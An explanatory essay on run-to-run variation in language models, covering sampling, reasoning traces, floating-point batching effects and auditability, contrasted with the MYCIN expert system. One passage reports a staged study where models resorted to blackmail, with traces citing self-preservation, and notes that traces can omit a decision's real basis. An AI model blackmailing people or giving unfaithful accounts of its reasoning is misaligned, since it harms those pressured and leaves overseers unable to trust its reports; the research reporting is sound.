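# Why a language model's answer and its reasons can change between runs, and what that means for audits

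## How a language model produces an answer, and what an audit asks of it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The pick is usually random, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer, or the same answer with different reasons.

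Organisations use language models on job applications, loans and patients' records, and the people affected may want to know why a decision was made. An audit tries to answer that by examining evidence of what the system did and on what basis. If the system is rule-based, the auditor can read the written conditions it applies. A language model instead produces its answer through a long series of random draws, from probabilities calculated using billions of learned numbers. How much an audit can establish depends on where those draws occur and what records of them survive.

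### From scores to a token

An English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers; the sentence "ChatGPT is great!" comes to six tokens. A model works with a fixed vocabulary of such pieces, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the text so far passes through the network, which computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

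$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, work through a customer-support system that has to choose its first action in a refund dispute. They shrink the vocabulary to four candidates and treat each as a single token: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1 the four exponentials are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. They sum to about 19.13, so looking up the order gets 12.18/19.13, or 0.637. The same scores give quite different probabilities at other temperatures:

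| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny | Chance that two runs pick the same token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 32% |

The last column comes from squaring each probability in the row and adding the squares. What temperature does is easiest to see in the ratio between two tokens, which depends only on the gap between their scores divided by $T$. Looking up the order beats escalation by a score gap of 1.15. That makes it about 3 times as likely at a temperature of 1, 10 times as likely at 0.5 and less than twice as likely at 2. The formula breaks down at zero, where it would divide by zero, so software that accepts a temperature of zero simply takes the most probable token. (Some variation survives even then, because small numerical differences between runs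 shift the probabilities themselves, mostly those between 0.1 and 0.9, as Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured.)

Many systems also trim the list of candidates before drawing a token. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least $p$, then discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. With $p$ at 0.8 and a temperature of 1, the support system keeps only "look up" and "escalate", whose probabilities total 0.839 and are rescaled to 0.76 and 0.24. Top-k sampling instead keeps a fixed number of tokens. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, explains that a fixed number lets in gibberish when a few tokens hold most of the probability and cuts off good candidates when many are about equally likely.

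To choose a token, the software lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and generates a random number in that range. In the untrimmed example at a temperature of 1, a number below 0.637 selects "look up", one from there to 0.839 selects "escalate", and so on. The algorithm that generates these numbers determines the whole sequence from a starting number, the seed, so reusing the seed reproduces the sequence. Hydari and Iqbal argue from this that two copies of a model with the same input and seed produce the same tokens. The copies compute the same probabilities, and the same seed gives the same draw, so they select the same token. Adding that token to both inputs leaves them equal, and the next step starts from the same position. This also requires matching numerical conditions, which are much easier to achieve on one's own machine than on a provider's servers.

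Anyone who hosts a model can set all of this, but customers of the leading companies often cannot. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the developer guide to its current models, requires callers to remove temperature, top-p and the reporting of token probabilities from their requests whenever the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise instructs callers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. Moonshot AI fixes top-p at 0.95 for Kimi K2.6 and does not let callers change it or the temperature. Some companies do accept a seed. Cohere warns that updates to the model may invalidate its seed, and OpenAI promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs from the older interface that accepts one. An outside auditor of GPT-6 Astra therefore cannot reduce the randomness of the sampling or see how close in probability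 the runner-up token was at any step.

### How one draw changes the rest

A run is one complete generation from a given input. Suppose one run of the support system draws 0.50 and writes "look up the order", while another draws 0.70 and writes "escalate the case". From then on, the network is scoring continuations of two different texts. An order number naturally follows a lookup, but it would make little sense after an escalation, where the model has to write a reason for escalating.

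Suppose, using invented rates, that runs starting with a lookup end in a refund 70% of the time, runs starting with a clarifying question do so 40% of the time, and runs with the other two openings never do. Before the first draw, the customer's chance of a refund is 0.637 × 0.7 + 0.142 × 0.4, or about 50%. The first draw changes it to 70%, 40% or zero, even though nothing about the customer has changed.

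Over a longer text, runs are almost certain to differ in wording. Even if the most probable token had a 99% chance at each of 300 steps, a run would follow the most probable path throughout only about 5% of the time. Most of these differences are harmless. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, proposed that a few "forking tokens" account for most of the differences in outcome, and found many examples across seven tasks, including some punctuation marks.

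*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a much larger follow-up, supports this and adds a warning about small samples. The researchers used resampling, which means keeping a text up to a chosen point and generating the rest afresh many times. Two 8-billion-parameter models answered 100 multiple-choice questions. At every token of the answer (every sentence, for the model that reasons at length), the researchers generated 200 continuations for each plausible next token and counted the final answers, which took nearly two billion tokens in total. The mix of final answers stayed constant or changed slowly along most of the text, but it jumped at a few forking points, sometimes after a single token.

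With only 20 continuations per position, by contrast, the mix seemed to jump everywhere. This was sampling error, and it shrank with the square root of the number of continuations, as sampling theory predicts. So when someone reruns a model a handful of times and sees the results vary, some of that variation comes from the small sample. The questions were short and the models small by current standards, and it is still unclear whether long, open-ended tasks have equally few forks.

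### The reasoning trace is a draw too

Many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is tempting to picture a hidden mechanism that picks a line of argument and then writes it down. Hydari and Iqbal caution against this: the model generates the trace token by token like any other text, and ordinary sampling is enough to explain why traces differ. (Some products do generate several traces and choose among them, but that is extra software around the model.) The finished trace becomes part of the input for the answer. The probability of an answer to a given question is therefore a sum over all the traces the model might have written:

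$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{\text{traces}} P(\text{trace}) \times P(\text{answer given trace})$$

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) starts from the same formula and distinguishes its result from the probability of that answer when the model skips the trace, which can differ. Nobody can compute the full sum, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ texts of just 20 tokens, and traces run to hundreds or thousands. In practice, people estimate it by generating many runs and counting how often the answer appears.

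An invented example small enough to compute shows what the formula implies. A model assesses a loan application. With probability 0.6 it writes a trace about the applicant's income, and then refuses with probability 0.9. Otherwise it writes a trace about credit history, and then refuses with probability 0.8. Multiplying along each path gives four possible runs:

| | Refuses | Approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
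| Trace about income | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Trace about credit history | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

The model's decision on this application varies less between runs than its reason for refusing. It refuses 86% of the time, so two independent runs reach the same decision with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%. Income is the reason in 0.54/0.86, or 63%, of refusals, and credit history is the reason in the other 37%. If two runs both refuse, they give the same reason with probability 0.63² + 0.37², or about 53%.

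Tests that look only at decisions would miss this. The chance of refusal rises from 86% to 90% when the trace turns to income, and falls to 80% when it turns to credit history. Bigelow and colleagues counted a position as a fork only when the mix of final answers shifted by at least 10 percentage points, so this position would not count, even though it determines the entire stated reason for the decision. Removing the randomness would hide the difference in reasons even more. A model that always took the likelier branch would write about income and refuse every time, so its record would contain no sign of the credit-history route.

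Real models also reach the same answer by different routes. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) applies the sum to unfinished traces. The researchers stopped a trace at various points, generated many continuations from each, and recorded how the probability of each final answer changed. In one maths problem, 12 was the most probable answer early on, but 18 later overtook it. Across sixteen models, those with similar accuracy could differ a good deal in when they favoured the right answer. Some did so from the start, while others recovered it late. The paper also has a category for runs that end in a wrong answer although the right one was still the most probable at the end of the trace. A log of such a run shows the error, but an auditor would need further runs from the same trace to see that it was bad luck.

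### Output, stated reason and basis

Experiments with planted hints have shown that traces can leave out what changed the answer, so we can't assume, as the loan example did, that the trace gives the real reason for the decision. We therefore need to distinguish the output, the stated reason and the basis. The output is what the system delivers, here a refusal. The stated reason is what the model writes to support the output, in the trace or in the reply to the applicant, here that the income is too low. The basis is the set of facts, rules and computation that actually caused the output. It might be the income, or it might be the applicant's postcode, with the sentence about income added because refusals in the training text usually included one. A trace is faithful if it reflects the basis.

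Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Branches* that the words of a trace can affect later text, since the model conditions on them, even when they describe the model's internal workings poorly. Sentences in a trace can also have little effect on what the model does. In a staged scenario where models resort to blackmail, the traces contained sentences about self-preservation, but resampling without those sentences hardly changed how often the models blackmailed someone. A reader of one trace would probably have taken self-preservation for the motive.

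Outsiders may not be able to read the trace. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that Anthropic never releases the raw chain of thought for these models, and that customers receive an empty field by default or a summary if they ask for one. A bank that logged everything it received from such a model would have the output and at most a summary of the stated reason, which is one step further from the basis than the trace is.

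### Three questions for an audit

An auditor investigating the refused loan can ask what happened in this run, whether it would happen again, and what caused it. These questions need different evidence, although people often treat them as one. Randomness makes some of them much harder to answer than others.

An auditor can use records to establish what happened. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the complete input as the software assembled it, the model's output, any action the software took from that output, the results returned by databases or other tools, and every retry or automatic check. Random sampling doesn't prevent this, because the log records the output that was sampled. A good log can show that the model refused the application and cited income, but not whether that was the usual result or a fluke.

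To find out whether the model would give the same answer and reason again, the auditor needs to rerun it from the start on the same input. In the example, a rerun repeats both the logged refusal and its reason 54% of the time, refuses on credit history 32% of the time, and approves the loan 14% of the time. A single approval would show that the refusal was not inevitable, but a single repeat refusal would show very little, because even a model that refused half the time would have an even chance of producing it. Estimating the 86% refusal rate takes many reruns. The typical error is about 11 percentage points with ten reruns, 3.5 with a hundred and 1 with a thousand.

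The input must also stay the same. If the system looks up a live credit file, the file may have changed by the time of a rerun a month later, and the rerun would then test a different case. Exact replay restores the seed and all other conditions to reproduce the recorded run token for token. It can confirm that a log is genuine, but a thousand replays give no more information than one about how often a result occurs.

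To find out what causes a refusal, the auditor has to compare runs under different conditions, because neither a log nor a count of reruns shows what would have happened if something had been different. The auditor can raise only the income figure in the application and generate many runs of both versions. If refusals drop sharply, income is part of the basis for the decision. If they stay at 86% while the traces still cite low income, the stated reason is not what drives the decision. For a finer comparison, the auditor can resample within a run, keeping the trace fixed and regenerating only the decision. This yields 90% refusals with the income trace and 80% with the credit-history trace, so the choice of trace changes the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Most of the refusal rate must come from what the two cases have in common, such as the application itself.

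Contrary to the claim that nobody can audit the basis of an answer across runs, an auditor with enough reruns can establish that 63% of refusals on this application rest on income and 37% on credit history, as long as the traces in the example are faithful. More reruns make these percentages more precise. But suppose the bank kept only its decision letter, which gives no reason, and the applicant wants to know the reason for the refusal in that particular run. However many reruns the auditor does, they can conclude only that the reason was probably income, with a 37% chance of being wrong.

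## MYCIN: a rule-based program that can show why it answered

In the loan example, the bank had not stored its reason for the refusal, so the applicant could not learn it. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, recorded every rule it tried and could print the relevant part of that record on request.

*Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects about a decade of work on MYCIN. According to its opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the project began as a plan to warn Stanford's doctors about inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions. The team soon realised that a program would need expert knowledge of antibiotics to assess a doctor's choice, so they built one that gave advice instead. A doctor typed in answers to questions about a patient, and MYCIN listed the organisms likely to be causing the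 infection and recommended drugs. In their 1973 grant application, the team had already promised that the program would explain its knowledge and justify its recommendations.

### Working backwards from a goal

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules, about 500 in the last version. Under Rule 009, for example, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and a coccus (round), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The team wrote all the rules from a library of 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule it had used into a sentence that a doctor could read.

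A separate part of the program, the inference engine, chose which rules to run. It used backward chaining, which starts from a goal and looks for facts that would settle it. To identify an organism, the engine collected every rule that could conclude its identity and tried them in numerical order. Rule 009 depends on the result of the stain, so finding that result became a new goal. MYCIN got some facts by asking the doctor and others by running more rules, whose conditions also became goals.

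Most of this evidence was uncertain, so each conclusion carried a certainty factor between −1 (definitely false) and 1 (definitely true). When a rule applied, the engine took the certainty of its weakest condition and multiplied it by the rule's own factor. Suppose the stain is certain and the round shape has a certainty of 0.7. Rule 009 then supports *Neisseria* with 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. If a second rule supports the same conclusion, the two values $X$ and $Y$ combine as

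$$X + Y(1 - X)$$

so a second value of 0.4 raises the total to 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44, or about 0.74. Evidence against the conclusion has a negative factor. In that case the engine added the two values and divided by 1 minus the smaller of their sizes, so a contrary rule at −0.5 would bring the total down to about 0.47.

These factors are not probabilities, and *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that their original definition was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. This is a fair objection to MYCIN's medical reasoning, but the inconsistency does not make its output vary between runs. The program stored the factors as whole numbers up to 1,000 because integer arithmetic took less computation. This also avoided the floating-point rounding that can shift a language model's probabilities between runs.

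### The WHY and HOW commands

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints rule 037, separating the conditions already established from the one still to be checked. The program has established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the infection also began outside hospital, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

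A second WHY moves up one goal and shows that the category matters because rule 003 uses it to identify the organism. HOW goes in the other direction, so when the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, the reply cites rule 027. For the gram stain, the reply is "You said so" with the number of the question, because the chain of reasons ends at an answer the doctor typed.

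MYCIN took these replies from a "history tree" that it built during the consultation. For every goal, the tree recorded which rules the program had tried and why any of them had failed. The program could therefore also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it found the one rule that could have supported streptococcus and identified the clause that had failed. That clause required a round organism, and this one was a rod.

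The record was detailed enough to check the arithmetic. In one case, MYCIN identified *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.74. The doctor's answer supplied 0.3, and three rules then raised the total to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. Running the formula backwards gives the rules' separate contributions as about 0.24, 0.15 and 0.42, so the last rule contributed the most.

MYCIN's explanation routines read the rules directly, but not the code of the inference engine. Programmers had written their knowledge of how the engine worked into each routine. If someone had changed the engine without updating the routines, MYCIN could have printed a wrong account of its own behaviour.

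### How rules and sampling differ for an auditor

MYCIN draws nothing at random, so the same rules and facts always lead to the same conclusion through the same chain of rules. An auditor learns nothing new by rerunning it on the same facts. In the loan example, by contrast, a rerun repeated both the refusal and its reason only 54% of the time. MYCIN's facts do include the doctor's answers, which could vary. For example, it asked whether an earlier drug dose had been "adequate", and two doctors might judge that differently.

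The reasons for MYCIN's conclusion are in its rules and history tree, which the program translates into a printed explanation. A language model samples its reasoning trace as well as its answer, and nobody can read its computation as a list of the conditions that led to the answer.

An auditor can also change one fact and see what happens. If the organism in the consultation were round rather than rod-shaped, rule 009 would apply instead of rule 037. Two runs are enough to show this, whereas a sampled system needs many runs of each version to separate the effect of the change from chance. But the changed fact may lead MYCIN to ask questions that weren't in the original consultation, and the auditor would have to find the answers elsewhere.

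Small changes can still have large effects in a rule-based program. MYCIN generally treated a condition as met only if its certainty was above 0.2, so moving a value from 0.21 to 0.20 could switch off a rule and everything that depended on it. In practice, the program was fairly robust. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book, describes a 1979 test in which William Clancey and a colleague rounded the rules' certainty factors to coarser scales and reran ten cases. Rounding to the nearest 0.2 changed the list of organisms in three cases and the recommended therapy in none. Even when rounding left only 0.5 and 1 as positive values, the therapy changed in only three cases.

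Errors in such a program can be traced to a specific part of it. MYCIN originally totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the first total to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of 0.8 then cut the result to 0.199, just below the threshold, and this occasionally led to wrong inferences. The team traced the fault to the formula and replaced it with the one above, which gives about 0.99 for the same evidence. The correction applied to every future case, and its effect on each was predictable.

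Correcting a language model is less exact. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026), a study of automated advice about university students, found that language models recommended help for too many of them. A prompt written to counter this made the system recommend help too rarely. A prompt changes the probabilities of many outputs at once, and the only way to learn by how much is to run the model again.

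### What MYCIN's rules left out

Clancey found the limits of these explanations when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. He expected the rules to be good teaching material because they had been good enough to solve cases. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982; published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1983) reports that MYCIN's explanations were of little help to students, because the program could show that it had used a rule but not why anyone should believe the rule.

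His best-known example, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (the version edited for the 1984 book), is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The rule does not include the medical reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) give a similar case, a rule that pairs the antibiotic carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside without including the fact that the two drugs work better together against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

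Other omissions matter more to an auditor because they hide a judgement. One rule applies only if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule writers included the age condition because they assumed that children are not alcoholics, but it looks like any other medical criterion. They also set the certainty factor for *Pseudomonas* in burned patients higher than the evidence alone justifies, because the infection is often fatal and they wanted doctors to consider it. Someone who read the number as strength of evidence would overestimate the evidence. The order of the questions sometimes had no medical reason and simply followed the order in which people had entered the rules.

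So WHY gave the conditions that produced a conclusion, but not the justification for using those conditions. That justification may be what matters to a patient harmed by a bad rule. Clancey also found that people other than the original authors had difficulty modifying the rules, which weakens the claim that errors are easy to correct. Five hundred rules are already hard to keep in mind, and in a much larger system, each rule could be readable while nobody understood how the rules interact. Rules can also be secret. A bank's staff may fully understand the rule-based processes that US banking guidance mentions, while an applicant the bank refuses may have no way to see them.

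### Repeatable is not the same as understandable

MYCIN was deterministic and, within those limits, intelligible. Its determinism did not by itself make it intelligible, because a system can have either property without the other.

In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used a language model with 4 billion parameters to classify people's records in four tasks, including mortgage lending and hospital readmission. They compared the model's scores for two possible answer words and applied a fixed cut-off, without sampling any text. Switching from 64-bit to strict 32-bit arithmetic changed none of the 204,204 decisions on any of three processors. The result is as repeatable as MYCIN's, but a rejected applicant could be given only a score as an explanation. The repeatability also depends on the arithmetic. Running a larger model in a compressed 8-bit format raised the share of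 people it selected in the employment task from 45% to 54%.

A lottery for school places is the opposite case. Nobody can predict who will get a place, and a new draw would admit different children, but the reason for each rejection is completely known. If the school publishes the list of applicants, the drawing procedure and the seed, any family can check the draw. A log could record a language model's draws just as fully, but the seed and probabilities would explain only which token was drawn, not why the model gave "refuse" a high probability.

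### One program, many outcomes

Legal scholars have long compared code to law, because if-then programs and legal rules both attach fixed consequences to stated conditions. In *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) argue that this comparison fails for machine learning. They call a process non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs, and also stochastic if probability theory can describe the variation. They argue that some variation in machine learning is not stochastic, because it comes from hardware and software details that programmers do not control.

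Cooper and colleagues' main example is a program that trains models to predict credit scores. Each time the program runs on a different part of the data, it produces a slightly different model, so one person could receive a range of scores. Two applicants' ranges may overlap, in which case only some of the models would tell them apart. The program therefore has no single score for a person until somebody chooses a model. Cooper and colleagues also cite an experiment in which repeated training with the same data and software seed still changed fairness measures by up to 12.6%. In some cases, that was enough for one model to meet a US legal threshold and another trained the same way to fail it.

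This argument concerns training, and the paper treats a finished model as deterministic. A sampled language model is not deterministic, so the same reasoning applies again after the lender has chosen a model, because each application still has a distribution of outcomes. This second distribution is easier to study, since an auditor can rarely retrain a model but can rerun it hundreds of times in an afternoon.

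The paper accepts that human judges vary too, but argues that officials have to answer for their decisions and face challenges to them, which gradually removes arbitrariness from the law. This is a good reply, but it relies more on accountability than on determinism. A lender that logs its runs, measures how much they vary and has to defend the result would meet much of the objection, even if its system has a random component. The paper also recommends studying distributions alongside individual decisions.

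### How often does the chosen action change?

Atkinson tried to measure this variation against a fixed alternative. The data came from 800 students at the Open University, each assessed at four points in a course. Every system had to choose one of five actions, such as a call from a tutor, a reminder or nothing. Three systems used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The alternative was a small neural network that always takes its highest-scoring action. Atkinson submitted each case ten times and counted how often a repeat differed from the first answer. The paper reports the results twice, and the figures disagree:

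| System | Temperature | Changed actions, main results | Changed actions, separate table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with document search | 0.7 | 11.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o with database queries | 0.1 | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o with a 12-number summary of the student | 0.1 | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| Fixed network | none | 0% | 0% |

Even the order of the second and third systems reverses. Two other figures contradict each other. At day 56, the third system reportedly recommended action for 43.6 percentage points more students than the benchmark did, so they could have agreed on at most 56.4% of students, but the main results give 89.8%. The tables probably come from different versions of the experiment. They support the conclusion that GPT-4o sometimes changed its recommendation on identical input, but give little evidence of how often.

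An average also wouldn't show how the changes are spread across cases, which would matter a great deal to an affected student. A rate of 11% could mean that every student's advice was slightly unstable, or that two actions were equally likely in 22% of cases and the advice in the rest never changed.

Atkinson acknowledges that the fixed network's zero is true by construction rather than a finding, because taking the highest score from a fixed calculation gives the same action every time. Atkinson, the paper's only author, works at the Sydney company Verificate and designed the system that includes the network. The paper presents this kind of fixed decision layer as a remedy that provides a complete audit trail, but the network has 624,261 learned parameters and no equivalent of MYCIN's WHY command.

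In the study's original run, the network agreed with the benchmark on only 8.6% of students at day 14 because a fault had exported its weights before training. It would still have given the same bad advice on all ten repeats, so finding zero changes between repeats doesn't show that the advice is good.

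## One thousand identical requests with random sampling switched off

Atkinson's fixed network never changed its advice because it always took the action with the highest score. A language model at a temperature of zero always picks the token with the highest score, so identical requests ought to produce identical text. In September 2025, Horace He tested this on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 requests with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

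Each text was 1,000 tokens long. The first 102 tokens were the same every time and ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 texts continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city. Later differences brought the number of distinct texts to 80.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store fractions in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The computer rounds after every addition, so the total can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers. For example, if 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0 because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1. But 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1. The post also adds up eight numbers whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random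 orders, and gets 102 different results.

Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number after 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 as well. In 32-bit format (FP32), both orders give the same total.

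### How other people's requests change the sum

A common explanation for the variation is the way GPUs, the processors that run these models, divide a sum among many parallel cores. If the GPU adds each partial result as soon as a core finishes, the order of addition depends on tiny differences in timing. Yuan and colleagues gave this explanation, and the Thinking Machines post quotes them before arguing against it.

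The post first shows that multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time, even though the cores work in parallel. GPU programs, known as kernels, can add results in the order they arrive, but the kernels used to generate text almost never do. Either one core computes a whole sum, or several cores compute parts of it and the kernel combines the parts in a fixed order. The order in which cores finish can affect the results of some other operations, including one common in training.

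Thinking Machines Lab traces the variation to batching instead. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of this batch rises and falls with traffic. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several of them. A sum of 100 terms might become five sums of 20, which the kernel then adds together, so rounding happens at different points even though the terms are the same.

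The server would produce the same outputs again if it received exactly the same set of simultaneous requests. But each user controls only one of those requests, so one user's text can depend on how busy the others keep the server, even though no information passes between users. Other scheduling choices can also change the text, such as whether the server processes a long prompt in pieces or reuses stored work from an earlier request.

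### Close contests between tokens

These rounding differences are usually far too small to change which token is most probable, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up. In another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so it wrote "have" and the two texts diverged from there.

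In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a small model on 100 maths problems in BF16 and again in FP16, a 16-bit format with slightly more digits. The texts differed on 59 problems. Where they diverged, the median gap between the top two tokens' scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the scores were exactly equal. At comparable points in texts that agreed, the median gap was about 5.9, which makes the top token roughly 365 times as probable as the runner-up.

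With sampling on, counts like the 992 to 8 split would estimate the model's probabilities for the two phrases. At a temperature of zero, they depend on how often conditions on the server put each phrase ahead. If the phrases were nearly tied, sampling at a temperature of 1 would have produced each one in about half the runs. An auditor's reruns at temperature zero are therefore a poor way to estimate a model's probabilities.

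### Different text, mostly the same answer

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of changing only the load on a server. Two models answered 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero under three loads: eight problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once.

| Model | Problems with changed text | Problems with changed final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) |
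| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) |

Each model's overall accuracy varied by only about 0.3 percentage points, because some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Someone who compared only the accuracy scores would have missed most of the changes. In these worked solutions, the wording of the model's stated reasoning changed far more often than its answer. Xin and colleagues did not count how often the solution method changed.

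When a model reasons for longer, small errors have more chances to affect its output. Yuan and colleagues ran models at a temperature of zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In BF16, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem maths competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. Its response lengths typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. On a set of 500 problems, more than 90% of its responses diverged at some point, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point.

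In FP32, 2.2% of the responses to those 500 problems diverged. The extra digits don't change the order of addition, but they make the rounding errors usually too small to change which token the model picks. FP32 also takes about twice the memory and time, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits when needed. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. Their tests varied the hardware as well as the batch size, so the 90% figure doesn't isolate the effect of server traffic.

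Customers of a commercial service can measure how much its outputs vary, even though they cannot see its traffic. For *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the responses as a tree. Each point in the tree is an opening that one or more responses share, and the tree branches wherever their next tokens differ. About 95% of the points had a single continuation, 5% had two, and 0.2% had more.

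The 95% is the share of points with a single continuation, not the share of responses that matched. Once a response has separated from all the others, every later point in it has a single continuation, because no other response passes through it. These points raise the percentage without showing that the model would repeat itself there. When Rinberg and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, 99.8% of the points had a single continuation. They attribute the difference to the controlled load and hardware, but the model was different too, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

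### Deterministic modes in serving software

A batch-invariant kernel adds the terms for each request in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. The simplest way to do this for matrix multiplication is to use one method for every batch size, which made the multiplication about 20% slower in Thinking Machines Lab's tests. Attention, the step that combines information from earlier tokens, needs a different solution because the text keeps growing. The kernel splits the tokens into pieces of a fixed size and lets the number of pieces vary. For example, it always splits 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, even if four pieces of 250 would spread the work more evenly across idle cores.

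With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. To measure the slowdown, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short responses with an 8-billion-parameter model. This took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the new kernels, and 42 seconds after some work on the attention kernel.

The two main open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced SGLang's in the same month as the Thinking Machines post. One test had produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials, and the new mode reduced this to one. The mode was about 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

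Neither program turns its mode on by default. vLLM's current documentation, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the feature as beta, and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists its own as disabled unless the operator adds a flag. Speed is one reason to leave them off. Xin and colleagues found that the two modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that, in its tests, a single request that needed determinism forced its whole batch through the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%.

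Newer designs reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) describes a system that pads batches to a fixed size, so that most ordinary fast kernels give repeatable results. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, also keeps the fast kernels but holds constant the few settings that would otherwise depend on the batch. It took 4% to 17% longer per token than the standard settings.

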